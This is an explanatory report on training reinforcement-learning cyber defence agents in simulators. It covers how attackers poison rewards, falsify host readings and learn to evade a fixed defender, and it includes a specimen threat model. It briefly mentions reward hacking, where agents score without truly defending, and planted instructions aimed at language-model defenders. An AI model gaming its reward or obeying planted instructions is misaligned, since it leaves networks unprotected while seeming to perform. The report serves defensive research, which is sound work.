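# Training cyber defence agents against simulated deception and reward manipulation

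## What a learned cyber defender is and how it can be misled

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to detect intruders on a computer network and respond to them without a person ordering each step. While an attack is under way, an agent might cut an infected machine off from its neighbours, reinstall it from a clean image, or move a service elsewhere. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed the field with the Alan Turing Institute and found that most earlier uses of AI in security only detected threats and left the response to people.

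The leading method for building these agents is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Because the agent learns by making mistakes, which would be risky on a live network, engineers train it in a simulated one called a cyber gym.

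An intruder who knows that an agent is guarding a network can target the agent itself, either by behaving so that it misreads the situation or by trying to corrupt the data and rewards from which it learns. Engineers can simulate these attacks and train the agent against them, but operational experience cannot yet show whether this makes a defender harder to beat in a real network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the evidence that one could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds.

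### One episode, step by step

Cyber gyms contain up to three kinds of agent. The blue agent, or defender, protects the network. The red agent attacks it, following either a fixed script or a learned policy. Green agents, which some papers call gray, simulate ordinary users, and the defender has to notice attacks amid their logins, file transfers and errors.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) provides a small worked case using CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which a blue agent defends a factory's network. One subnet holds user machines, another holds the servers that support them, and a third holds the operational server the factory depends on. Every episode starts with the red agent in control of one user machine. From there it must find other hosts, list their services, exploit a vulnerability, raise its privileges to root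 (full control of the machine) and finally disrupt the operational server, a step called Impact.

At each time step the blue agent first receives an observation. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the simulator that the challenge runs on, explains that an agent gets data only on the parts of the network that its tools could plausibly report on. Even the outcome of its own last action may come back as "unknown".

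The agent then picks one of 145 actions. Monitor scans the whole network, and Analyse examines one host in detail. Several actions set up decoys, which are fake services that slow the attacker down. Remove expels an intruder who has not yet gained root but fails against one who has. Restore works in both cases but incurs a penalty. The agent can also do nothing. The simulator computes the effects and returns a new observation and a reward. This repeats for 30, 50 or 100 steps.

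Human defenders would also want to disconnect a suspect machine, but Challenge 2 has no action for this. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) adds an Isolate action, with a penalty of 0.2 points for isolating a user machine and 0.5 for an operational one. This action leaves the intruder's session intact, so an attack can resume as soon as the blue agent reconnects a host it has not cleaned.

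The reward in the original challenge is never above zero:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts under red control − 1) − (servers under red control) − (1 if blue used Restore) − (10 if red achieved Impact)

The subtraction in the first bracket cancels the initial foothold, which the blue agent cannot remove. If the red agent controls three hosts and one server while the blue agent restores a machine, the score for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

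### The decision process in numbers

This set-up is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). S is the set of states the network can be in, A is the set of actions, and R is the set of rewards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Ω is the set of possible observations, O(o | s, a) is the probability of observation o given state s and action a, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

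"Partially observable" means the agent receives only o, never s. For example, suppose one host in ten is compromised, and a detector raises an alert on 80% of compromised hosts and 5% of clean ones. After an alert, the chance that the host is compromised is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

The discounted return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … Suppose γ = 0.9, the penalties are those of Challenge 2, and the episode has three steps left. If the blue agent ignores a real intruder, who takes over the operational server at the second step and disrupts it at the third, the rewards are 0, −1 and −11, and the return is 0 − 0.9 − 8.91 = −9.81. If the agent instead restores the machine at once and that ends the intrusion, the return is −1.

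The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A defender has to estimate it from observations. If readings like the current ones accompany a real intruder half the time, waiting has an expected return of 0.5 × −9.81, or about −4.9, compared with −1 for restoring, so the agent should restore. If they accompany an intruder one time in twenty, waiting has an expected return of about −0.49 and is the better choice. The break-even point is near one in ten. An attacker therefore only has to bring the apparent risk below that point and does not need to disappear from the readings.

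Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the best value it estimates for the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) does this with a neural network. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising them for actions that led to better returns than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, limits how much an update can gain from large changes in those probabilities. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at a 20% change, so if an action turned out better than expected, raising its probability from 0.30 to more than 0.36 doesn't improve the training objective any further.

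Both kinds of algorithm learn a policy solely from the observations and rewards supplied in training, with no independent definition of an intrusion. An attacker who can manipulate those inputs can therefore influence the policy.

### The gyms and what their rewards count

Three gyms recur in this literature. CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, models a network as a finite state machine in which every action has preconditions and effects. It is the basis of the CAGE Challenges. The first two challenges concern a small enterprise network, the third a group of drones, and the fourth a larger network defended by a team of blue agents.

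In CAGE 4, the red agent starts in a contractor's network and works towards a headquarters and two deployed military-style networks. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the green agents can use all the systems, and one occasionally falls for a phishing message, which gives the red agent access to a new host.

CyberWheel comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In their slides for *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024), Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues describe how it turns an attack into an observation. A red action generates a basic alert with its source, target and technique. Simulated detectors then drop some alerts, add noise to others and add a few false ones. The agent receives only the resulting alerts, encoded as a list of numbers. In the version that Mukherjee and colleagues used, the list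 records whether each real host has an alert now and whether it has ever had one.

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), at the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, built FARLAND. Unlike the other two, it was designed from the start to include red agents that try to mislead the learner, alongside the usual ones that steal files or disrupt services. Its blue agent receives counts of events on each host, such as file copies, web requests, failed logins and scans.

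| Gym | Main blue actions | What the reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | inspect, place decoys, remove, restore | hosts and servers under red control, use of Restore, Impact |
| CAGE 4 | the same, plus blocking and allowing traffic | lost user work, unreachable services, Impact, use of Restore |
| CyberWheel, decoy set-up | place a decoy, remove one, wait | penalties for attacks on real hosts, gains for attacks on decoys, cost of each action |
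| FARLAND, ten-host example | isolate a host, migrate it to a new or existing fake network | gains for trapping or containing the attacker (trapping earns more), penalties for acting against innocent hosts |

Penalties differ enough between environments to change what counts as good play. In CAGE 2, placing a decoy uses a time step but carries no other penalty. In the baseline that Mukherjee and colleagues took from CyberWheel, the blue agent loses 20 points for placing a decoy, 1 for removing one and none for doing nothing. Rice and colleagues also found that the reward tables in CAGE 4's documentation omit the penalty for Restore.

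*Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the green agent in CAGE 2, which simulates users, as a source of false positives. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the challenge's evaluation leaves out the green team, so a defender can score highly without having to tell an innocent user from an attacker who imitates one. One reason to simulate users, according to Molina-Markham and colleagues, is that without them the agent may learn to react to any activity on the network.

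### Two meanings of deception, two of reward manipulation

Writers on cyber defence use "deception" for tactics of both the defender and the attacker. Most often they mean the defender's decoys (fake hosts, services or credentials), which waste an intruder's time or reveal the intruder's presence. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) cites earlier evidence that decoys delay attackers even when the attackers know that the defender uses them. In work on the security of learning agents, "deception" means that the attacker chooses behaviour that makes the defender misread the state of the network.

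The attacker and defender can deceive each other in the same episode. In FARLAND, the defending blue agent may move a compromised host into a fake network while the attacking red agent sends traffic that looks like a normal user's. This report uses "attacker deception" for the red agent's tricks and "decoys" for the defender's.

Attackers can mislead a defender directly or indirectly. Direct manipulation alters the defender's readings or rewards, for instance by editing a log. Indirect manipulation produces real events that give the defender a false picture, without tampering with the instruments. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider indirect manipulation the more realistic threat.

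Reward manipulation also has two meanings. One is that an attacker corrupts the reward before it reaches the learner. In the three-step example, ignoring the intruder gave rewards of 0, −1 and −11. If the attacker can replace the −11 with 0, the return from waiting rises from −9.81 to −0.9, which is higher than the −1 for restoring. The agent would then learn to leave an intruder alone even when the intrusion is certain.

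The other meaning involves no attacker. Hicks and colleagues use "reward hacking" for an agent that gains a high reward without producing a valid defence. A reward scheme can easily leave room for this. For one of the schemes they tried, Mukherjee and colleagues asked a language model for reward values that would make the blue agent more proactive, and it gave 20 points for placing a decoy plus 2 more on every later step. Taken alone, those values reward the agent for decoys whether or not an attacker is present. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn more generally, in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, that dense rewards, with many hand-made penalties and bonuses, can bias agents towards riskier solutions.

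The two problems need different fixes. Protecting the channel that carries the reward doesn't correct a badly chosen reward, and a well-chosen reward can still be tampered with.

### Poisoning, evasion and adversarial training

Poisoning is manipulation during training that aims to make the defender learn a bad policy. Some papers call it a "causative attack". One example is the corrupted reward described above. Another is a red agent that fills the training episodes with harmless-looking activity, so that the defender learns to associate readings with the wrong outcomes. To poison a defender, an attacker needs a way to influence its learning. If the defender finishes its training in a private simulator, the attacker can reach it only through the software, logs or traffic used to build it. If the defender keeps learning after deployment, the attacker has a continuing opportunity to poison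 it. The usual defences are filtering the training data, controlling its sources, and using learning methods that limit the effect of a small share of corrupted samples.

Evasion happens after training, when the policy is fixed. The policy's estimates may be sound for the conditions it learned in, but the attacker causes readings that lead the agent to act wrongly. In the worked example, the attacker makes an intrusion produce readings that, in training, accompanied an intruder only one time in twenty. The agent waits, which would have been the right choice if those odds still held.

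Adversarial training is the standard defence against evasion. Engineers train the agent on manipulations, or against opponents, chosen to make it fail. As in poisoning, someone deliberately gives the learner misleading experience, but here the engineers keep the reward accurate. An agent that waits because of a faked reading still receives the full −11 when the server goes down, and over many episodes it can learn to give that reading less weight.

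In its strictest form the aim is to find the policy π with the best worst case,

max over π of ( min over ρ in M of the expected return G when π faces ρ )

where M is the set of attacker behaviours ρ that the engineers simulate. Practical training only approximates this, since nobody can search every policy or find the worst attacker in M at each update. Even an exact solution would carry no promise about behaviour outside M, and a real intruder is under no obligation to stay inside it.

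## Choosing which manipulations to simulate

Before engineers can train a defender against manipulation, they have to decide which attacker behaviours to simulate. They record that decision in a threat model, which states what an attacker can reach, what the attacker knows and what would count as a successful attack. The target in this threat model is the defending agent, rather than the servers and data that a company usually lists as targets, so it has to cover every way an intruder could change what the agent observes, what it learns from or what its actions do.

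### The channels into a defender

*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) lists five places where an attacker can interfere with a reinforcement learning agent: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory and the actuators. The experience memory stores past steps, which some algorithms, such as DQN, sample repeatedly during training. The actuators carry out the agent's actions. In the paper's self-driving car examples, an attacker can change the environment by moving obstacles on the road, or change the sensor reading by dazzling the camera with a laser.

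In a company network, most of the sensors already exist. As *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) points out, current security tools take in host and network data and turn it into alerts. The table lists the access an attacker would need for each of the five channels in an ordinary organisation. It splits the sensors into two groups because the access needed differs so much between them.

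| Channel | What it is in a company | Access an attacker needs | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network environment | real logins, file transfers, scans and errors | a user account or one compromised host | during learning and afterwards |
| Sensors on a host | logging and alerting programs on that machine | root on that machine | during learning and afterwards |
| Network sensors and central log store | traffic monitors and the database that collects alerts | administrator rights on those systems | during learning and afterwards |
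| Reward signal | analyst verdicts, alerts and service checks, plus the script that combines them | a way to mislead one of those sources, or write access to the script | while the agent learns |
| Experience memory | files or memory on the training server | access to that server or its storage | while the agent learns |
| Actuators | host software that patches or restores, switches that isolate | root on the host, or control of the switches | during learning and afterwards |

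A defender built on a language model has a further weakness, because an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads.

### Can an attacker alter the readings directly?

Researchers disagree about whether direct manipulation is a realistic threat. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained defenders for a network of 32 nodes and 48 links in which a central controller program configures the switches. The defender receives 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). One version of the attacker flips the sign of 5% of the rewards. Another changes two node readings per step, so that one clean node appears compromised and one compromised node appears clean.

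*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) moved the second attack to a network of 100 nodes and 172 links and let the attacker see only part of it. Both papers assume that the attacker can alter the readings, and they examine the effects.

Molina-Markham and his co-authors reject that assumption, first in the FARLAND paper and again in *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021). They argue that altering observations or rewards directly means tampering with traffic and client logs, which encryption and other cryptographic methods can prevent. The FARLAND paper adds that an intruder capable of so much tampering would be powerful enough to get in without exploiting the learning agent. They consider indirect manipulation and interference with the agent's actions more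 realistic, but they do not test this claim.

Later work outside network defence has not settled the matter. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reverses part of the ranking, arguing that tampering with sensor data is generally easier than manipulating an agent's actions. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes directly altering observations as a widely adopted setting. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, the attacker influences the victim only by interacting with it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly leaves aside the disputed question of how the attacker gains the ability to change observations.

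A company can better choose which manipulations to simulate by asking which machine produces each reading. An intruder with root on an employee's laptop can stop the logging program, delete entries before they leave the machine, or install a substitute that reports normal activity. FARLAND's emulator already gives the red agent much of this power. Molina-Markham and colleagues describe a remote-control program on a compromised host that can replace the behaviour of any other program there. When a simulated user acts on that host, the red agent can stop the expected observations from appearing.

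Digital signatures usually can't stop an intruder with root on a laptop from sending false reports, because the intruder can sign them with the laptop's key. Signatures do show that a report was not changed in transit, and they stop the intruder from forging reports from hosts that the intruder does not control. If each host also sends its log entries immediately to a store that it cannot rewrite, evidence of how the intruder got in will survive.

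The false negatives and false positives in Han and colleagues' attack therefore require different access. To create a false negative, an intruder only has to falsify the report of a host it already controls. In the 2018 paper, when Han and colleagues restricted their general-purpose attack to a few nodes, the attacker had controlled every false-negative node from the start. The false positives involved clean nodes, and signed reports would prevent an intruder from forging them. But the intruder can often get the same result by scanning a clean host or sending it attack traffic until a sensor raises a genuine alert.

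Data from sensors outside a host can be used to check the host's own reports. FARLAND can collect data through a monitor that runs at a lower virtualisation level than the hosts, so an intruder inside a virtual machine would have to break out of the machine to alter the monitor. Ordinary laptops rarely run on top of such a layer, so independent evidence about them comes mostly from network traffic.

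The same applies to actuators. If software on the laptop carries out a patch command, the intruder can block the patch and report success. If a switch cuts the laptop off from the network, the intruder would need control of the switch or its controller to interfere, and FARLAND's worked example assumes that both are safe. Whether sensors or actuators are easier to attack therefore depends on where each one runs.

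For most companies, the simulator should therefore include false reports from compromised hosts about themselves and real activity that misleads sensors elsewhere. A simulated attacker that can freely rewrite any host's readings represents an intruder who has taken over the central log store. That is possible, but it belongs in a separate, labelled test because the results are weak evidence about the more common case.

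### Where a deployed defender's reward comes from

A simulator computes rewards from the true state of the network. In *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), for example, the blue agent loses 0.1 when the red agent gains root on a host. On a live network, defenders can only infer this from evidence. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) review 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They give continued access to ground truth for rewards as an example of an unrealistic assumption. They found unrealistic assumptions that would rule out real deployment in 10 of the papers and less serious ones in another 9.

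The reward in the 2019 paper by Han and colleagues shows which parts a company could measure. With the two constants that scale its penalties set to 1, it reduces to:

reward = 1 − (unreachable nodes ÷ all nodes) − r_c × (newly compromised nodes) − (r_m if blue moved the critical server)

Here r_c is the penalty per compromised node and r_m is the penalty for moving the server. If the critical server is compromised or the action is invalid, the reward is −1 instead.

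Service checks, which regularly test whether a server responds, can count unreachable nodes. The company knows when its own agent moved a server. Only alerts or an analyst's investigation can supply the number of newly compromised nodes. Suppose r_c is 0.1, eight of 100 nodes are unreachable and the intruder has just compromised one more node. The reward should be 1 − 0.08 − 0.1 = 0.82. If the count comes from alerts and the compromised host reports itself clean, the intruder raises the reward to 0.92 without changing the reward script.

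Analyst verdicts are harder to manipulate because a person can compare several sources, but they arrive late and cover only the cases that someone investigates. Service checks arrive quickly but don't detect an intruder who copies files while leaving every service running. An agent trained on service checks alone would have no reason to stop the theft, and would lose reward if it isolated the machine.

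All this matters only if the agent uses rewards after deployment. Han and colleagues (2018) assume it does, since their defender keeps gathering data and updating its model while online. Many organisations would be more cautious and freeze the policy after training and testing it. A typical frozen policy receives no reward, so attackers can poison rewards only in the training pipeline.

An intruder can influence a defender's training through company data. Molina-Markham and colleagues note that engineers can fit simulated user behaviour to real logs and network traffic. If a company retrains its defender every few months using recent logs, an intruder who was present when the company recorded them had a chance to influence the defender's next policy.

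The rule about frozen policies has an exception. Some agents learn in context, meaning that they adapt to a record of their recent actions and rewards without changing the network's weights. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who corrupt a fraction of those rewards at test time. Freezing such a defender's weights does not stop an attacker from manipulating it through its rewards.

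### The choices to put in writing

McFadden and colleagues found that 39 of the 66 papers they reviewed left at least one part of the agent's decision process unclear, which makes it harder to audit how an attacker might reach it. They recommend that every study list its deployment requirements, including privileges. For an attack on the defender, the first choice to record is whether to use poisoning or evasion, which depends on whether the agent is still learning.

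The second is the attacker's knowledge. Behzadan and Munir separate knowledge of the agent (its algorithm, parameters and reward) from knowledge of the environment. A white-box attacker can inspect the policy itself. Without that access, a black-box attacker may train a surrogate defender on the same task to find out which false readings mislead it. In the 2018 experiments by Han and colleagues, black-box attacks were only slightly less effective than white-box ones, even when the surrogate used a different learning algorithm.

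The 2019 paper concludes that keeping the model secret is not an effective countermeasure. The attacks generally did more damage when the attacker could see 51 of the 100 nodes rather than 34, because the surrogate was then more like the real defender. These surrogates learned the same defence task as their targets, whereas a real intruder might have to guess the available actions and the reward, but it would still be unwise to rely on secrecy.

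The next choices are which hosts the attacker controls and how many readings it may falsify. The limit has to count hosts and steps, because limiting the size of each change, as research on images usually does, makes little sense for a reading that is either 0 or 1. In the 2019 paper, Han and colleagues allowed one or two false positives and the same number of false negatives per step. The attacker had to choose them from lists of four, six or eight clean nodes and two compromised ones.

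With six clean nodes on the list, an allowance of one reading of each kind per step harmed the defender more than an allowance of two, probably because the smaller allowance let the attacker poison more steps. The specification should therefore also limit the number of steps affected. It should also say how the engineers pick the hosts. Han and colleagues first ran the attack without limits and kept the nodes that it used most often, whereas a real intruder has to work with whichever machines were easiest to break into.

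An evaluation needs to report ordinary detector errors separately from those the attacker causes. The 2018 defender's detector caught 90% of compromised nodes and raised no false alarms before the attack. With ten compromised nodes, such a detector misses one on average even without manipulation.

The last choice is how to define a successful attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts an attack as effective if it increases the safety cost at all, which is too low a threshold for deciding whether to deploy a defender. Han and colleagues record whether the critical server is compromised and how many nodes the defender preserves. Both measures are useful because an attacker may be satisfied with making the defender shut down healthy machines.

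### A specimen for a 100-host company

The specification below is for a company with 88 employee computers, 11 ordinary servers and one payroll server. Its figures are illustrative, though the limits on false readings follow the 2019 experiments.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Type of attack | evasion of a frozen policy that receives no rewards |
| Knowledge | no access to the policy's weights or to other hosts' alerts; a map of 50 hosts; a surrogate trained on that map |
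| Hosts controlled | one employee computer at the start, up to ten later, with root on each; test random hosts and the most damaging ones separately |
| False negatives | up to two controlled hosts per step report themselves clean |
| False positives | no forged reports; real traffic may trigger alerts on up to two clean hosts per step |
| Duration | false readings in at most 30 of 100 steps |
| Actuators | patch and restore commands may fail silently on controlled hosts; isolation at the switch works |
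| Ordinary errors | the detector catches 90% of compromised hosts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones per step |
| Outside the test | takeover of the log store, network controller or training server |
| Success for the attacker | the payroll server falls in at least 5 percentage points more episodes than in the same intrusion without manipulation, or the defender isolates at least five more healthy hosts on average |

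The simulator first computes the true state and applies the detector's ordinary errors. It then overwrites the reports of the chosen controlled hosts. To create false positives, it generates misleading traffic and lets the simulated sensors respond, so an attempt to trigger an alert can fail, as it could on a real network.

If the company retrains the agent on its own logs, it needs a second specification for poisoning. An attacker who controls 10 of 100 hosts would supply about 10% of the host records if every machine logged equally, so 10% is a starting estimate of the share of training data the attacker can falsify.

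Each exclusion depends on a fact about the company that somebody should check. For example, if the same administrator password opens the employee computers and the log store, an intruder with root on one laptop may soon be able to rewrite any host's reading. In that case, the stronger attack that Han and colleagues simulated belongs in the main test.

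## Simulating deceptive attackers and decoys

A threat model can allow an intruder to trigger alerts with real traffic, but it doesn't specify which traffic to simulate. Random noise is easy to add, but it simulates a weak attacker, because a capable one would choose its activity for its effect on the defender. In the FARLAND paper, Molina-Markham and colleagues propose simulating this choice in two steps. The attacker first finds the observation that would most bias the defender, then infers which permitted network actions would probably produce it.

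### From a target observation to a plan

Call the target observation ô. The attacker looks for the ô that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ ], where the blue agent draws its actions from π(a | ô; θ)

Here r̂ₜ is the attacker's own reward at step t, such as a gain for each stolen file, and θ is the set of weights in the defender's neural network. Molina-Markham and colleagues describe an attacker who pursues this objective while the defender is still learning, so that ô also influences the next version of θ. This is poisoning, while the same objective with a fixed θ describes evasion.

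One suggestion for the first step is to adapt earlier attacks that added noise to the images an agent sees. In an invented example, a successful theft is worth 10 to the attacker. If a compromised host shows failed logins and scans, the defender isolates it 90% of the time, so the attack is worth 1 on average. If the host shows only a steady stream of file copies, the defender isolates it 10% of the time, so the attack is worth 9 on average. The attacker would therefore try to make the defender see only file copies.

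The second step is harder in a network than with images, because the attacker can't set the readings directly and has to cause them. FARLAND describes the behaviour of red agents and simulated users, which it calls gray agents, with generative programs. These programs make random choices as they run. Each run leaves a trace x, a record of what the agent did, and the program assigns every possible trace a probability. The attacker wants the posterior distribution over traces, meaning their probabilities given that the target observation appeared:

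p(x | ô) = p(x) × p(ô | x) ÷ p(ô)

The prior p(x) is the probability of the trace before any observation, and the likelihood p(ô | x) is the probability that this trace produces ô. Real programs have too many traces to list, so Molina-Markham and colleagues propose approximating the posterior with Gen, a programming system built for this kind of inference.

With only two plans, the calculation fits in a table. The figures are a toy case.

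| Plan | Prior | Likelihood of ô | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copy the files at once | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| B: copy them at the pace of a routine backup | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the posterior. Plan A is more common in the program, but plan B is the more probable explanation of the target observation, so the simulated attacker would favour B.

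The prior needs care because it can change which plan the recipe favours. With priors of 0.9 for plan A and 0.1 for plan B, the posteriors would be 0.6 and 0.4, so the recipe would favour plan A even though plan B is six times as likely to produce ô. That makes sense if the prior reflects how feasible each plan is, but if it only reflects what intruders usually do, it makes the simulated attacker too conventional. An attacker who can freely choose either plan should compare the likelihoods, which is equivalent to giving both plans the same prior.

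The two steps also interact, because the most damaging observation may be hard to produce. Suppose one target observation is worth 9 to the attacker but appears only 60% of the time under the best plan, while another is worth 7 and appears 95% of the time. If a failed attempt is worth 1, trying for the first is worth 5.8 on average and trying for the second is worth 6.7. A simulator that always aims for the most damaging observation would therefore miss the better attack.

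### What happened when FARLAND's attacker imitated users

The FARLAND paper's experiment used a simpler attacker than this. In a network of ten nodes, the red agent tried to find and steal a valuable file. An episode ended when it stole either the real file or a fake one, or after 100 steps. The blue agent earned the highest reward for trapping the attacker in a fake network.

Molina-Markham and colleagues first trained defenders against an ordinary attacker that followed known techniques. They compared three algorithms at several learning rates: PPO, A3C (another policy-gradient method) and APEX-DQN, a version of DQN that gathers experience from many simulations in parallel. Training ran for about 5 million steps, or 120,000 episodes. In the best runs, the defender learned to let the attacker "win" inside a fake network. APEX-DQN's average reward approached 1 at a learning rate of 0.0001,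 but PPO with a learning rate of 0.01 settled on a policy that let the attacker steal the file most of the time.

They then trained APEX-DQN again with the same configuration, but let the attacker add actions that looked like a normal user's. This time the attacker stole the real file in most episodes, and the defender failed to learn a suitable policy.

The defender faced the deceptive attacker throughout training, so this result shows that including deceptive attackers in a gym doesn't guarantee a robust defender. One possible explanation is that the observations contained too little information. FARLAND's defender sees only event counts. If an attacker can make a compromised host produce the same counts as an innocent one, the defender can't use those counts to tell the hosts apart, even with a better learning algorithm. It would need another sensor or a longer history. Alternatively,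 the observations may have contained enough information, but APEX-DQN needed different settings to use it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it includes no deceptive-attacker results for PPO or A3C.

Molina-Markham and colleagues tested no remedy. They left the full implications of the inference recipe to future work, along with methods for protecting the defender and measuring that protection. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that imitating users was enough to defeat this learner. It does not establish how much more damage an attacker could do by running both steps.

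### Training an attacker to evade a fixed defender

The attacker can also skip the explicit search for ô and learn by trial and error which actions mislead the defender. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, takes this approach in CAGE Challenge 2. The black-box attacker couldn't alter the defender's observations, but it could play against the trained defender as often as it needed.

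Meijer first trained a PPO defender for 4 million steps against the challenge's two scripted attackers. B-line uses knowledge of the network's layout to head straight for the operational server, while Meander explores one subnet after another. Simulated users were active during training and testing. An earlier version of the defender had chosen Restore nearly half the time, even when the attacker lacked privileged access, so Meijer raised the penalty for Restore from 1 point to 5. The finished defender would have ranked around twelfth in the original competition.

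The attacker struggled to learn even which actions were valid when it trained against the full defender, so Meijer first trained it against a passive defender that only monitored the network. After 600,000 training steps, it could reliably disrupt the operational server within 25 steps. It then trained for another 2 million steps against the full defender, whose policy stayed fixed.

Most earlier research on trained adversaries gave the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, but Meijer found that this didn't teach the attacker to reach the server. In several versions, the attacker retook a machine each time the defender restored it, collecting a reward each time. Meijer raised the reward for disrupting the server from 10 to 25 and added bonuses for scanning and exploiting it.

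Meijer then ran 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. The defender wins if the attacker never disrupts the operational server.

| Attacker | Defender's average reward | Attacker gained privileged access to the server | Defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

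The defender's win rate fell by about 40 percentage points, to 59.4%, and then to 49.4% when Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps. Even the 59.4% may overstate how well the defender protected the server. In most of the episodes the defender won, the attacker had already taken control of the server, and the defender restored it just in time to prevent the disruption. An intruder who wanted to copy data from the server might have succeeded in nearly every episode.

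Ranking the two threats by average reward alone would also have put them in the wrong order. The defender scored better against B-line than against Meander, although only B-line ever got into the server. Meander reduced the defender's reward more, by holding less important machines.

In sample episodes, Meijer saw the trained attacker use genuine events to distract the defender. To keep a machine it held on the enterprise subnet, the attacker would return to a user machine it had taken earlier and escalate its privileges there again. The defender tended to respond to the user machine, which gave the attacker another step to move towards the server.

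It is less clear how much of the 40-point drop came from deception. The trained attacker also found routes that the scripted attackers never used, and it learned to keep trying when a decoy blocked an exploit. Meijer admits that its apparently illogical moves were hard to interpret because they could be deliberate distractions or leftovers from incomplete training. A useful control would be an attacker trained to the same standard against a different defender. If that attacker did almost as well against this defender, the problem would be that the scripted attackers were too easy, and the distraction would matter less.

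The thesis tested one defender and no countermeasures, but it is stronger evidence than the FARLAND experiment in that it reports how often the defence failed and uses a public simulator. FARLAND's code is closed, and as Meijer points out, its creators did not implement the adversarial attacker they described.

### How decoys enter a simulator

The defender can also mislead the attacker with decoys. To simulate a decoy, engineers have to decide what it looks like to the attacker, what happens when the attacker interacts with it, and what the defender learns from that interaction.

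In CAGE 2, any exploit aimed at a decoy service automatically fails and alerts the defender. When a host has several services, the attacker uses the highest-ranked exploit 75% of the time, so a well-chosen decoy can draw attacks away from a real weakness. Simulated users never touch decoys, so every decoy alert comes from an attack. On real networks, though, inventory software and curious employees may also connect to decoys.

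Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator released in April 2021 for training attackers, originally had no fake machines. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* added them to an example network of nine machines by copying existing machines and connecting the copies alongside the originals. The study compared two main kinds of fake machine. A "decoy" looked real but refused every connection. A "honeypot" could be taken over, but it contained only fake credentials and links to nonexistent machines.

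The attacker gained 1,000 points for controlling a real machine and 5,000 for winning the episode. It lost 100 the first time it touched a decoy or honeypot and 10 for using a fake credential. Four attackers played against this network with no active defender. Two used forms of Q-learning, one tried every credential it found, and one acted at random.

Honeypots were much better than decoys at stopping the attackers from taking over the whole network. The deep Q-learning attacker succeeded 58.64% of the time overall with decoys along the route, compared with 18.68% with honeypots. The simpler Q-learning attacker succeeded 65.04% of the time with decoys and 27.36% with honeypots. The attacker that relied on credentials never succeeded with either. Fake machines near the start of the route worked better than those near the end.

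The paper presents these early results as a sanity check on the simulator. The random attacker succeeded 59.08% of the time against decoys, slightly more often than the deep Q-learning attacker, so the experiment gives little evidence about skilled intruders. The 100-point penalty for touching a fake machine is also artificial, since a real intruder loses no points and may not find out about the alert until the defender responds. In the simulator, an attacker that replays the same network can use the penalty to learn which machines to avoid.

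### Learning where to put decoys

A defender learns to place decoys the same way it learns its other actions. Engineers add decoy placement to its available actions, and the reward reflects what happens afterwards. The winning CAGE 2 defender had nine decoy actions tailored to particular hosts, according to *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* (2025). When a host had no room for another decoy, the agent automatically used Remove instead.

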